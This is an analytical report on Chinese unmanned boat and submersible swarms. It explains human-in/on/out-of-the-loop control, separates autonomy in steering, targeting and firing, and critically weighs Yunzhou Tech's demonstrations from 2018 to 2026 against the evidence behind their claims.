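# Chinese unmanned boat and underwater vehicle swarms, and the role left to people

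## Unmanned vessels, swarms and the people who control them

Unmanned vessels are boats and submersibles with no crew aboard. A person on shore or on another ship may steer them remotely, or onboard software may do it. Navies want them for long, dull or dangerous work, such as hunting mines, watching a strait or trailing a submarine. Several navies, including China's, are learning to send them out in groups. An operator can watch and steer one boat but cannot steer thirty at once, so the machines have to make some of the decisions. Chinese engineers and officers differ on which decisions those should be.

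### Boats, submersibles and gliders

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) stays on top of the water, where radio and satellite signals can reach it. *Development and Key Technologies of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (邱, 孟 and colleagues, 2023) lists its usual jobs as patrol, mine clearance, reconnaissance, submarine hunting and relaying messages for other craft. The lead author, Qiu Zhiming, is a specialist in shipborne weapons at the Chinese navy's research institute. Chinese USVs began with one task each and have since moved towards several. The review gives the example of the state shipbuilding group's JARI-USV, a combat boat that carries both sensors and weapons.

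An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is hidden when submerged, but it loses its radio link. Seawater stops most radio waves within a short distance, so the vehicle has to come up or communicate by sound. Small UUVs are also limited by energy because their hulls only have room for small batteries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed Chinese models around 2021 and found that most could not run for more than 24 hours before recharging. That figure is now old, and it never applied to every type. Extra-large UUVs, which are the size of a small submarine, can carry enough energy to travel thousands of kilometres.

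Gliders avoid the battery problem by hardly using a motor. A glider makes itself slightly heavier than water to sink, then slightly lighter to rise, and its wings turn part of each descent and climb into forward motion. This is slow but uses very little energy. *Assessing the Progress of China's Underwater Warfare* (羅 and 陳, 2026), a Taiwanese navy journal article, reports that Tianjin University's Haiyan is 1.8 metres long, glides at up to 1.3 knots and can work for 30 days over about 1,000 kilometres. The article takes these figures from an online encyclopedia. A glider has to surface to transmit its data, which CSET considers a weakness. Gliders' low speed makes them better suited to listening and measuring than to pursuit.

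Larger ships, called motherships, can carry unmanned vehicles to their working area, launch and recover them, and perhaps direct them. The best-known Chinese example is the Zhu Hai Yun, an 88.5-metre research ship that can itself sail under remote control.

### What makes a group a swarm

In a swarm, the vehicles share information and adjust to one another. If one boat is lost, its neighbours spread out to cover its sector. If an intruder appears, three boats might leave the patrol line to surround it while the rest close up. Ten boats that follow separate routes loaded before departure are a convoy, and if one breaks down, the other nine carry on as before and the gap stays open. *Cooperative Control and Game-Theoretic Methods of Multiple Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a Chinese review of boat swarms, attributes the difference to a communication network among the boats and a method of cooperative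 control. It gives formation keeping, interception and encirclement as typical tasks.

Qiu and colleagues describe the same difference as a change over time. They write that early tests in China and abroad relied mainly on pre-programmed formations with little intelligence. They contrast these tests with two US Navy demonstrations, in 2014 and 2016, in which boats progressed from coordinating their movements to dividing up a task among themselves.

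Boats can adjust to one another without each making its own decisions. Yan and Guan (2025), in *Development Status and Key Techniques for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems*, distinguish three ways of organising control. In a centralised group, one unit collects the position and state of every vehicle, decides for all of them and sends commands. This makes supervision easy, but the failure of that unit can paralyse the group. In a distributed group, each vehicle decides from what it senses and what its neighbours report. This is more robust but requires more computing and more messages, and because no vehicle has complete information, two of them may choose conflicting plans. A layered group falls between these, with decisions made at several levels. The obvious place for a person in a centralised group is alongside the unit that decides, but a distributed group has to be designed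 to give a person a role.

The word "swarm" also covers groups that mix different types of vehicle. Yan and Guan call a group "cross-domain" when it combines aircraft, surface boats and underwater vehicles. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues judged that Chinese work on these mixed groups had started late and was still at the stage of demonstrating self-organising communication and simple task decisions.

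### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for human control refer to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene in time.

Suppose an armed boat is patrolling off a harbour at night. It detects a vessel that transmits no identification, classes it as suspicious, follows it and aims a gun at it. If a person is in the loop, the gun stays locked until an operator checks the camera picture and approves the shot. If a person is on the loop, the boat warns the operator that it will fire in, say, twenty seconds, and it fires unless the operator cancels. If the person is out of the loop, the boat fires when its own criteria are met and the operator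 learns of it afterwards.

If the link breaks, a boat that needs a person's approval to fire will not fire, but a boat that fires after a countdown unless a person cancels will fire on schedule, because no cancellation arrives. The human was on the loop and is now out of it, even though the software has not changed. The same thing happens if the link works but is slower than the countdown. This is a real worry under water, where sound takes about two-thirds of a second to travel a kilometre.

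*Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels* (孙, 2024), from the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, suggests using a screen of cheap unmanned boats and drones to guard valuable targets against explosive-laden boats like those used in the Russia-Ukraine war. The screen would quickly confirm a suspicious intruder and strike as soon as it had found it. This wording describes the speed of the response and leaves open whether a person would approve each strike.

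These terms are used loosely. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI ethics, notes that "in the loop" does not appear in formal UK or US doctrine. Its own definition is stricter than the one above, since it requires human input at every stage and not only before firing. The Chinese phrase is 人在回路中, literally "person in the loop"; direct translations of "on the loop" and "out of the loop" would be 人在回路上 and 人在回路外. Chinese authors do not always use the phrase to mean a rule about firing. A 2020 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), applies it to a whole era of warfare and does not address who would authorise firing. It argues that warfare built on information networks had the person in the loop because it depended mainly on human intelligence, whereas the coming AI-driven warfare will have "data in the loop", with people assisting the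 machines in reconnaissance. Similarly, when Qiu and colleagues write that the control loop in the American demonstrations needed no human participation, they are discussing how boats coordinate a task, not who would authorise firing.

### Movement, target choice and firing

It is therefore safer to ask separately how the system decides where the vehicle goes, what it treats as a target, and whether it fires. A system can be autonomous in one of these decisions and tightly controlled in another. A moored sea mine is an extreme case, since it cannot move but explodes without a person's approval.

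Autonomy is most advanced and least contested in movement, which does not involve deciding whom to attack. *Advances and frontiers of key technologies in intelligent navigation* (楼, 徐 and colleagues, 2025) reviews the software that lets an unmanned ship sense its surroundings, plan a path and control its motion. It starts from autonomous voyages of hundreds and even thousands of kilometres. A PLA Daily article (2023) similarly says that unmanned craft in mixed formations should keep station and evade threats automatically while carrying out task orders from crewed ones, but adds that their autonomy was still low.

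The distinction between choosing a target and firing on it comes from the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon by its "critical functions". Its *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a statement of its views for a meeting of experts in Geneva, divides these into selecting a target (including searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it, and does not include steering. However, the ICRC's *自主武器系统* (2017), the report of its 2014 expert meeting, records that no internationally recognised definition existed.

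In the harbour example, the boat may search and follow by itself while an operator decides whether to fire. This gives a human control over firing, but that control means less when nobody can check the choice that came before it. Suppose the boat has sorted forty radar contacts and presents one as hostile. The operator who approves the shot has judged one picture, after software dismissed the other thirty-nine contacts. *Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies*, a Chinese survey from 2024, describes the general problem as a contradiction between a system's autonomy and its controllability. The contradiction is sharper for some of the three decisions than for others, and an argument for autonomy in steering should not count as an argument for autonomy in firing.

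### Who does the Chinese work

Yunzhou Tech, also known as OceanAlpha, is a Zhuhai company that builds unmanned boats and is the most visible Chinese firm in surface swarms. State institutions have a longer history of underwater work. Harbin Engineering University began its "Smart Water" series of underwater vehicles in 1991, and CSET ranks it among the three main developers, with the Shenyang Institute of Automation and the state shipbuilding group. The university's Wukong vehicle worked at a depth of 10,896 metres in 2021. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has built vehicles shaped like manta rays, which flap and glide. CSET also cites a 2019 Chinese list of 159 underwater vehicle projects at more than 40 universities.

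The China Ship Development and Design Center in Wuhan works closer to the fleet. Its staff wrote the 2025 navigation review with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a numbered PLA unit. Qiu works at the Naval Research Academy, also translated as the Naval Research Institute. Two navy schools, the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao and the Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan, are also important. These organizations have different interests. Companies want to sell boats, universities want to solve control problems, and naval schools have to consider what officers would do with the results.

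### What each kind of source can prove

A company video, such as Yunzhou Tech's 2018 film of 56 small boats, can prove that the boats existed and moved in a certain way at least once, but it cannot show what was steering them. A pre-programmed formation and a self-organising swarm may look identical from a drone overhead, and the company chooses which attempt to publish.

State media reports may add a date, a place or a military unit. They are good evidence of what the authorities want people to believe, and fair evidence that some event took place, but much depends on what the reporter had to work from. 羅 and 陳 state that two Chinese theatre commands have repeatedly held drills with underwater vehicles since 2020, including minelaying drills. They support this claim about five years of exercises with thin evidence, a *Global Times* article of December 2025 whose headline reports an analyst's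 view of what an "AI shot video" implies.

Journal reviews are more careful, and their admissions of difficulty are especially useful, since researchers with naval ties gain little by advertising weakness. Qiu and colleagues concede, for instance, that poor underwater communication makes it hard to track the vehicles' state in real time. However, reviews usually report trials second-hand, and details shift as one author copies another. 羅 and 陳 date a Harbin Engineering University test with six to nine small underwater vehicles to 2021, but their source, *Research advances in the development status and key technology*, is a review published in February of that year, so the test was very probably earlier. Outside analysis can be inconsistent too. 羅 and 陳's article classes China's HSU-001 underwater vehicle as extra-large but gives its length as 4.57 metres, and it lists both an endurance of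 48 to 72 hours and a mission of about a month.

*A decision architecture for unmanned surface vessel swarms using large language models* describes a system in which a language model, software trained to produce text, commands a group of boats. In simulated hunts of four boats against one, success rose from 20% under conventional rules to 80%. In simulated battles of ten against ten, it rose from 25% to 75%. These gains are large, but they depend on the rules written into the simulation and were measured against one conventional method and one simulated enemy. They do not show how often the system would succeed at sea, where it could face waves, jamming and a cleverer opponent.

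Satellite images sold to outside buyers are hard to fake. They can show a hull's size and whether it was at a pier on a given day, but they don't reveal anything about its software. Ship tracks are useful and limited in the same way. A plot of the Zhu Hai Yun entering the Philippine exclusive economic zone in July 2025 shows where the ship went, but not what any vehicles aboard it did.

None of these sources states doctrine, the official guidance on how forces are to fight. Some journal authors are military personnel, but the rank or unit number beneath a title only identifies their employer and doesn't make their proposals orders. Burke, Gunness and colleagues, in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that without recent combat to observe, the best indication of how the PLA would fight is the operational concepts it develops under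 Communist Party guidelines. Journal articles are much weaker evidence. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, treats PLA writing on AI as a debate, in which many authors expect officers and machines to make decisions together. Even a single article can be quoted in support of different "Chinese positions". The review by Qiu's team maintains that unmanned systems at sea still need people to command them and intervene, but it also recommends a path of development that goes from fewer people to none.

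There are four main views on what role people should keep, and they can overlap because they concern different decisions. Some writers want a person to set the task (the area, the goal and the limits) and leave the boats to divide the work. Others would put a crewed ship in charge, close enough to direct the group as events unfold. Some conclude that each underwater vehicle must decide alone, because orders may not reach it in time. And some insist that a person must keep the decision to fire, whatever else is left to the machines.

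## Yunzhou Tech's boat swarm demonstrations, 2018 to 2026

Yunzhou Tech started out in water sampling. Its founder, Zhang Yunfei, and fellow students in Hong Kong built a prototype boat for measuring water quality in 2008, and he set up the company in Zhuhai in 2010. The company later took on military work. According to a long 2018 article on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the *Global Times* newspaper, it had worked on more than ten state research projects since 2014 and several military prototypes, including a "high-speed cooperative" boat for the navy. The article also credits the company with China's first multi-boat exercise, in 2016, but gives no details. The earliest evidence that outsiders can examine is a television show from February 2018.

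### The bridge display, February 2018

On 15 February 2018, 81 unmanned boats sailed under the newly completed Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge as part of the Spring Festival Gala, state broadcaster China Central Television's (CCTV) Lunar New Year's Eve variety show. According to Ocean News' *Oceanalpha Celebrated the Chinese New Year with an Amazing USV Show*, which relays Yunzhou's account, a 7.5-metre boat led 80 others, each 1.6 metres long, in the shape of a lit arrow. They passed through the bridge's arches, then regrouped into the characters 启航, "set sail". Yunzhou had built nearly a hundred boats in the two months before the show.

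The boats measured their positions with inertial sensors and satellite navigation, sharpened by a correction signal that reduces the usual error of metres to centimetres. To hold and change formation, the company used a tracking method "based on the virtual leader combined with the path". In the textbook version of this method, a programmer draws a path for an imaginary point, the virtual leader, and gives every boat a fixed offset from it. At time t, boat i should be at

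pᵢ(t) = p₀(t) + R(t)dᵢ

where p₀ is the position of the imaginary point, dᵢ is the boat's offset, and R turns the whole pattern to face the direction of travel. Each boat compares this position with its own and steers to close the gap. To turn an arrow into a Chinese character, the software replaces one set of offsets with another and moves the boats to their new places without collisions.

If the company used the method in this form, the boats adjusted in real time to wind, waves and one another, while people had chosen the path, the shapes and the order of events beforehand. The company may have given the boats more freedom, for instance by letting each one pick its own place in the next shape, but it did not publish the details. The show did not test how the boats would react to a surprise, such as whether they would close the gap if one of them sank.

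The sea conditions are also uncertain. Huanqiu reports sea state 3, which normally means waves of about half a metre to a little over a metre, while Ocean News mentions only wind and "rippled waves". Keeping two characters legible with boats 1.6 metres long would be much harder in metre-high waves than in ripples.

Zhang insisted that this was more than a performance, and pointed to seabed mapping and to measuring a wide stretch of ocean at many points at once. Much of the engineering applies to this work because survey boats also have to follow planned lines at fixed distances from each other. Pursuing a vessel that is trying to get away is a different problem because no one can plan the route in advance.

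### Fifty-six boats off the Wanshan islands, May 2018

The company's next demonstration had an openly military theme. In late May 2018 it published a video of 56 small boats manoeuvring off the Wanshan islands, south of Zhuhai. Zhao (2018) reported it on 30 May in *Oceanalph puts on tech demo*, drawing on a company statement. A week later, in a fuller article, *Unmanned vessels alter sea battles*, Zhao (2018) added that the company had not disclosed the exact location. Observers believed it was the Wanshan Marine Test Field, a testing area for unmanned ships then being built with money from the company and the Zhuhai city government. No account mentions a naval or police unit, so the company's engineers presumably set the task.

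Huanqiu lists six things that the engineers tested:

- *Rapid assembly*: scattered boats gather into a group.
- *Formation keeping*: they hold their distances while under way.
- *Change of shape*: the group rearranges itself, as it did at the bridge.
- *Obstacle avoidance*: the boats go round an object without running into each other.
- *Dynamic task assignment*: jobs pass to particular boats during the run and may change hands.
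- *Fault-tolerant control*: the group carries on when something in it fails.

The last two would distinguish a swarm from a convoy, but they are the hardest to verify from a film. Ten boats that peel off towards an island look the same whether they divided the work among themselves, a computer on shore assigned it, or an engineer programmed it in advance. To test fault tolerance convincingly, the company would have to switch off boats at random and count how often the rest still finished the job. It published no such count and did not say how many attempts the film was cut from.

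Global Times' later article *Unmanned high-speed vessel achieves breakthrough in dynamic cooperative confrontation technology* (2021) reports that the trial verified route planning, formation control and the resolution of conflicts between boats, and demonstrated automatic changes of formation. It does not mention task assignment or fault tolerance. The journalist may simply have shortened the list, but the omission is a reason not to rely on those two items.

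At the end of the film, the boats form the Chinese characters *junmin*, shorthand for combining civilian and military development, and then the outline of an aircraft carrier. A larger boat runs down the middle of the "flight deck" while an inset shows fighter jets taking off. Kelsey Atherton, an American writer on military technology, took the larger boat to be crewed and imagined one fast boat directing dozens of unmanned ones. The Defense Post's *China releases video of 56-boat drone swarm near Hong Kong* describes it as unmanned and probably an L30, a patrol boat from Yunzhou's range. If the boat was crewed, someone aboard could have been directing the group. The film does not settle this, and neither account gives evidence about where the controls were.

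The company called its idea a "shark-pack tactic" and said that such swarms would overwhelm enemies in sea battles. Huanqiu conceded that the bridge show had been partly a performance, and described the Wanshan trial as "real combat", using the quotation marks itself. Outside observers were more skeptical. Atherton noted that the boats were unarmed, that the network linking them might have a short range, and that an enemy might disrupt it electronically. Warrior Maven's *Video shows a swarm of 56 small, unmanned boats* calls it a "rudimentary demonstration", which seems about right. The film is good evidence that 56 small boats could, at least once, move close together without colliding, but it shows no opponent. The Chinese press described the water as rough but did not give a wave height.

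### The record claims

Chinese reports presented the trial as a world record but disagreed on the previous record. China Daily's *Drone boats perform as fleet amid Wanshan islands* (2018) gives it as 40 boats, held by the United States, but names no exercise or source. Huanqiu gives it as 13 boats, in a 2014 US Navy trial. Atherton counted four boats in the US Navy's first swarm in 2014.

The US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which funds the service's science and technology, organised that trial. Its announcement, *The Future Is Now* (2014), describes two weeks of runs in August 2014 on the James River in Virginia. As many as 13 boats took part, under "either autonomous or remote control". They escorted a valuable ship, then left it to surround a simulated enemy vessel. The Chinese figure of 13 therefore has a basis, but it includes boats that a person was steering remotely.

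It is harder to establish how many of the boats steered themselves. Naval Technology, a trade publication, reported that five unmanned boats worked together within a fleet of up to 13, which also included crewed and remotely controlled boats. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Firm Develops Swarming Drones to "Besiege and Expel" Vessels* (2021) also gives five, and adds that one operator controlled them. A Navy picture caption on the site of NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes four "remotely operated" boats moving to block a target on 13 August. Another Navy caption, reproduced by Federal News Network, describes eight unmanned boats doing the same a day later. None of these counts is close to 40. The groups evidently changed from run to run, which would explain why writers who each looked at one picture or one summary reported different totals.

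Yunzhou used many more boats than the Americans, but it is much less clear that its boats could do more. The American boats had to switch tasks when an intruder appeared, whereas published descriptions of the Wanshan trial mention formations, obstacles and task assignment but no moving opponent. The Office of Naval Research also stated that a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire. Yunzhou's boats carried no weapons, and the company announced no such rule.

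In 2021 the Global Times still called the 56-boat trial a world record for unmanned ship swarms, although the same company had put 81 boats on the water in the bridge display three months before that trial. The claim holds only if the bridge display does not count as a swarm, which is a defensible view given the evidence about preset paths. But Zhang cited both events when he said that his company was far ahead in numbers. No report names an independent body that checked either total. Guinness World Records did certify a later Chinese underwater record, for 116 small vehicles in a swimming pool in August 2026, according to Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash*.

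### Six fast boats, 2021

After 2018 the company moved from many small boats to a few fast ones. China Daily's *Sea show at air show* (September 2021) reported that Yunzhou would present "dynamic confrontation" technology at the Zhuhai airshow, for law enforcement and "the protection of maritime rights", the usual Chinese term for asserting the country's claims at sea. The company's stand had boats, models and a multimedia sand table.

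The company then posted a video, which the Global Times reported at the end of November. In it, six high-speed boats patrol, detect an unknown vessel, share what they sense, follow it at speed, record evidence, cut it off and drive it away. The newspaper placed the scene in "Chinese sea territory" without saying where. It said that throughout, the boats "can make decisions completely on their own".

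This is the strongest claim of autonomy in the series, but its support is weak. The newspaper gave no source for it. It also wrote that the boats *can* decide, which describes an ability and doesn't establish how the company made this film. Nor did it specify which decisions it meant. Boats chasing a vessel have to settle which of them go left or right, how close to come, and when to break off. Before that, a person or the software has to conclude that the vessel is an intruder and not a fishing boat with a broken radio. The software may have played no part in that judgment, even if it handled the chase well. A person could have picked the target and pressed a button, leaving the boats to work out the whole chase unaided.

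The newspaper also did not describe the other vessel. If it held a steady course, the engineers could have worked out beforehand where the boats would meet it. If its skipper was free to turn and double back, the boats would have needed to predict its movements, replan and avoid each other at speed, and the film would be much stronger evidence of their abilities. The newspaper did not give the boats' speed, the sea conditions or how they "expelled" the vessel.

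Some of the best reasons for caution come from unnamed industry experts quoted in the same Global Times article. They said that fast unmanned boats have trouble holding a course and staying stable in high seas, and that to work together they must also sense each other, merge their data and decide on action. They added that "many unknown technical difficulties" remained. The Maritime Executive read the report as describing a capability still in development. Other outlets were less careful. DefenseMirror, for example, repeated the sentence about complete independence almost word for word, with no further evidence. Readers who saw the claim in several places might think that several sources had confirmed it.

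Zhang told the newspaper that his company was at a similar level to the United States. For a rough comparison, a team from Johns Hopkins University ran six mid-sized inflatable boats as an autonomous group at up to 35 knots in 2017, according to The Maritime Executive. Yunzhou matched the number of boats four years later, but without a published speed it is unclear whether they performed as well.

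The company showed a smaller group to a live audience at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow. Global Times' *China displays large unmanned vessel, surface drone group at airshow* (2024) describes four boats moving between side-by-side, single-line and S-shaped formations, making mock assaults on floating targets and intercepting a fast-moving one. Yunzhou said that all four were mass-produced models, and the scenarios came from the daily work of marine police and maritime safety agencies. A live show is harder to edit than a film, so this is somewhat better evidence that the boats could do these things on demand. However, the company planned the routine, could rehearse it and knew the water. The newspaper stressed that the boats had to adapt to wind, waves and currents before they could plan together, but a good autopilot could also adapt to those conditions, so this alone does not show that the boats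 planned jointly.

### The L30 patrol off Zhuhai, March 2026

The setting was again police work in March 2026, when a CCTV report on a formation of L30 patrol boats off Zhuhai included an actual police command centre. The report was part of 无人之竞 (roughly "The Unmanned Contest"), a series on CCTV's military channel. The L30 is 7.5 metres long and reaches 35 knots. CCTV gives its range as more than 300 nautical miles. ITnews, a Ukrainian site, notes that exhibition material from 2024 gave 220, and suggests that CCTV's figure is for a newer or differently equipped version. ITnews names the maker as OceanAlpha, Yunzhou's other name.

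Most reports date the exercise to 25 March, but this is probably the date of publication. Huanqiu carried the text of CCTV's report that day, and it says only that the scene had taken place "recently". Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm*, the main English account, gives 25 March as the date of both the exercise and China's release of the footage. *¿El fin de los portaaviones?*, in the Colombian magazine *Semana*, gives 30 March, but the exercise in this footage cannot have taken place then because the report was already online on 25 March.

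CCTV's account is unusually useful on who decides, because it describes the patrol stage by stage. The water command centre of the Zhuhai police planned the route, and the boats followed it to the patrol area on their own. When the group had to change formation, a command terminal issued the instruction, and the system then rearranged the boats and worked out a course for each. In the patrol area, the boats stopped and scanned their surroundings with radar and cameras. According to the report, a command system uses AI to quickly produce a plan for responding to an intruder. The boats then blocked the vessel's course from several directions and stopped it. The report says that they encircle a vessel after receiving an order, and that they can also ram the target to disable it "if necessary".

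In this account, people plan the route and an order precedes the encirclement, while the boats and their software handle navigation, spacing and the details of the manoeuvre. That is close to task-level control, in which a person sets the job and the machines divide it. Deng Ke, an engineer at a Guangdong research centre for unmanned boats, told CCTV that each boat can sense and "think" and that the group breaks a large task into smaller ones. But his examples concern formations, routes and dividing work, and he did not say that the boats choose whom to stop.

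Compared with this, the 2021 phrase "completely on their own" looks like an overstatement, or at best a loose description of the chase alone. The two accounts do not prove that the company made its boats less autonomous in the meantime, because they concern different boats and a police force has its own reasons to keep an officer in charge. Both sets of boats may well have run the same software, with the Global Times describing the part that runs by itself and CCTV describing the whole operation. Either way, the more detailed account, which includes orders, deserves more weight.

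CCTV does not say who gives the order to encircle, or whether a person has to approve the plan that the AI system has produced. A human is in the loop if an officer reads the plan and can reject it, but if the system sends out its own plan as an "order", the word is not evidence of human control. It is also unclear whether a person has to approve ramming, which can sink a small boat and kill the people in it even though no one has fired a weapon. CCTV presents ramming as something the boats can do and does not report that they did it. It also does not give the number of boats or operators, or say whether the vessel they stopped was free to evade.

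Foreign outlets filled some of these gaps without showing how they knew. Army Recognition calls the exercise the first operational test of an L30 swarm. It says that the boats time their approach to reach the target together, that the group can tolerate losing members, and that human operators authorise the mission. These claims are plausible, and it would be valuable to confirm the one about human authorisation, but none of them appear in CCTV's text. In Taiwan, 陳's *中國測試L30無人艇蜂群 可自動包圍目標、限制航行空間* repeats the Army Recognition version and describes ramming as "controlled contact". *Semana* asked in its headline whether this was the end of the aircraft carrier, although the L30 is a small boat, shorter than many yachts. ITnews interprets the report more soberly, describing the swarm as a tool for patrol and law enforcement rather than a strike weapon like the explosive boats of the Black Sea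 war.

CCTV's series was also a showcase of Chinese unmanned weapons for a home audience. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that the series featured robot wolves and a swarm of 96 aerial drones under one technician, and closed on 27 March with a submersible shaped like a manta ray. CCTV gave an operator count for the aerial drones but not for the boats.

### The naval boats of July 2026

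A video that spread on social media in July 2026 shows several small, camouflaged boats running at high speed in formation close to the Chinese coast. A commentary on China.com, dated 30 July and taken from a personal blogging account, identifies them as a combat boat shown at the September 2025 military parade in Beijing. The blogger puts its displacement at only thirty or forty tonnes, and concludes from the number of boats that the type has entered mass production.

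The footage, as the commentary describes it, does not prove swarming. The commentary calls the boat a "crewed/uncrewed switchable" type, meaning it can sail with or without people aboard, so each boat in the video may have had a helmsman. Human crews have kept fast boats in formation for a century, and an outside camera cannot record any data passing between boats. In the scene described, the boats do not meet an obstacle or lose a member, so nothing happens that would distinguish a swarm from a well-drilled crewed formation. Mass production is also a guess, because the footage shows only that the builder made several boats. The commentary does not name that builder, so the footage is not evidence about Yunzhou Tech.

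CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025), from the state's English-language broadcaster, credits the parade's unmanned maritime formation with "independent target identification, and group-based attacks". It names unmanned submarines, submersibles and minelaying systems in that formation, but not the switchable boat. The quoted claim is a parade caption about a whole category of equipment, and no trial that anyone can inspect supports it.

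The next Zhuhai airshow runs from 7 to 13 December 2026 and will give more space to maritime and unmanned equipment. Báo Mới's *Triển lãm Chu Hải 2026* (2026), a Vietnamese preview, points out that keeping formation in a programmed scenario does not show that a group of aerial drones can organise itself when an enemy jams its links. The same applies to boats. In a more useful demonstration, an outsider would steer the target, some of the links would be cut without warning, and the failures would be published. The table shows how far the demonstrations to date fall short of that.

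| Demonstration | Seen | Claimed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge display, February 2018 | 81 lit boats form an arrow, then two characters | Automatic formation changes and collision avoidance; sea state 3 | How much the boats decided beyond following a preset path; the real sea state |
| Wanshan islands, May 2018 | 56 small boats move in groups, avoid obstacles and form a carrier outline | Live task assignment, tolerance of faults, a world record | Preset routes or live decisions; wave height; whether the larger boat had a crew |
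| Interception video, 2021 | Six fast boats follow a vessel and cut it off | Decisions "completely on their own" | Who chose the target; whether it could evade; place and sea state |
| Zhuhai airshow, November 2024 | Four boats change formation, run at floating targets and intercept a fast one | Joint planning that adapts to wind, waves and currents | How much of the routine the company had programmed beforehand; sea state |
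| L30 patrol, March 2026 | Several boats patrol in formation and surround a vessel | AI response plans; ability to ram | Number of boats; who gives the order to encircle or ram; sea state |
| Naval boats, July 2026 | Several camouflaged boats run fast in formation | Mass production; ability to fight as a group | Whether crews were aboard; the maker; any exchange of data between boats; sea state |
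| All six | No account describes live weapons fire | No account claims a test under jamming | Performance under jamming; number of operators |

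## The view that a person sets the task and the boats divide it

Chinese research on boat swarms commonly starts from the fact that one operator cannot steer dozens of boats. Peng, Wu and colleagues write in *Coordinated control of multiple unmanned surface vehicles* (2021) that boats coordinating among themselves greatly reduce the load on their operators and can work for longer and on a larger scale. The usual solution is task-level control, in which a person sets the task and the boats divide it.

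Peng and colleagues at Dalian Maritime University assume this division of labour and hardly discuss it. Their review is about how to hold a path or a formation in wind and current. They call the US Navy's 2014 trial "semi-autonomous" without explaining what the sailors did. They end with seven directions for research, including unreliable networks, collision avoidance and more trials at sea, and none concerns operators. *海洋无人航行器异构编队控制技术* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of mixed unmanned formations for naval combat, lists four directions, which are also purely technical.

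CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), an engineering standard, describes more fully what happens to an order. It comes from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, and universities and companies drafted it to cover unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Adoption is voluntary, so the standard is evidence of how engineers think such a system should look, not of naval rules.

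In the standard, an order arrives from a superior and software turns it into a plan. The software interprets the order's intent, constraints and priorities, then ranks the targets. It splits the task into pieces that vehicles can carry out separately, forms the vehicles into groups, drafts and improves several plans, and then assigns the pieces. An operator at a terminal watches the vehicles' positions, condition and progress, and can issue orders or intervene.

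The ranking of targets is the surprising item. The standard defines this step as filtering and ranking objects by their value, the situation and the system's abilities. The Chinese word 目标 can mean either "goal" or "target", so the phrase might refer only to putting goals in order, but the word "objects" in the definition suggests targets. If so, the software helps to decide what the task is aimed at as well as dividing it among vehicles.

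### An interception, step by step

Suppose an officer orders eight boats to guard an anchorage overnight and stop any vessel that enters without permission. The boats must not leave the area or go within 50 metres of another vessel.

The officer contributes most at this first step, but the software still has to translate the order. CICC describes turning an abstract goal into positions, times and priorities that a computer can use. The phrase "without permission" is hard to translate. The software might check each vessel against a list of permitted ones, or treat any vessel that transmits no identification as an intruder. Under the second rule, a fishing boat with a broken transmitter becomes a target. The standard does not require the officer to check the translation before the boats leave.

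Next, the boats search the area. Peng and colleagues distinguish between guiding a group along a trajectory, which fixes where each boat must be at each moment, and along a path, which fixes only the line and lets the software control progress along it separately. A path suits a patrol better because a boat that slows down for a ferry does not have to race to get back on schedule. Under task-level control, the software would draw the patrol lines from the area on the officer's chart. In the L30 patrol off Zhuhai, however, the police command centre planned the route, so people kept more of this step than the theory requires.

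At two in the morning, one boat's radar picks up a contact. CICC assigns software to detect and identify it, assess the threat and infer its intentions. The standard lists performance measures, including the detection rate and how accurately the system recognises intent, but it sets no minimum score and does not require an operator to confirm the result. There is good reason to want confirmation, because Peng and colleagues judge that unmanned boats still recognise targets and obstacles imprecisely and too slowly. Marine radar has a long range but also blind zones, cameras struggle in fog, and laser sensors are accurate but unreliable in bad weather.

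One recent design would make it easier for a person to check the contact. In *A decision architecture for unmanned surface vessel swarms using large language models*, one program detects vessels, a second describes the scene in ordinary language, and a third turns the description into commands. The second program described scenes correctly 93.5% of the time. An officer could read a description in seconds and compare it with the camera picture, but the abstract mentions no human reader and describes the text as going straight to the third program.

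The boat that detected the intruder now has to share its track with the others, which may be too far away to see the intruder themselves. Boats in distributed groups do this routinely. Under what Peng and colleagues call decentralised control, each boat acts only on what it can observe itself, so a boat on the far side of the anchorage would start moving late. The review treats the exchange of tracks as a problem of networks and estimation and does not discuss what the operator should receive. CICC's terminal has to show the general situation, but the standard does not require it to show the image that led the software to classify a vessel as a threat. An operator who sees only a red symbol on a chart can supervise the chase but has little basis for questioning whether the vessel is a threat.

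The group then divides the work. Tao, Wu and Wei (2024), in *Research on Cooperative Denial Strategy of Multiple Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching workers to jobs, to match boats to suspicious vessels. In its basic form, it minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of sending boat i to job j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the boat goes there and 0 if it does not. Each boat takes one job and each job gets one boat. The same method can fill positions around a single intruder. Suppose boat A can reach the north side in two minutes and the south side in three, while boat B needs three and nine. If A takes the nearer position, B arrives in the south after nine minutes. If A goes south instead, both boats are in place after three.

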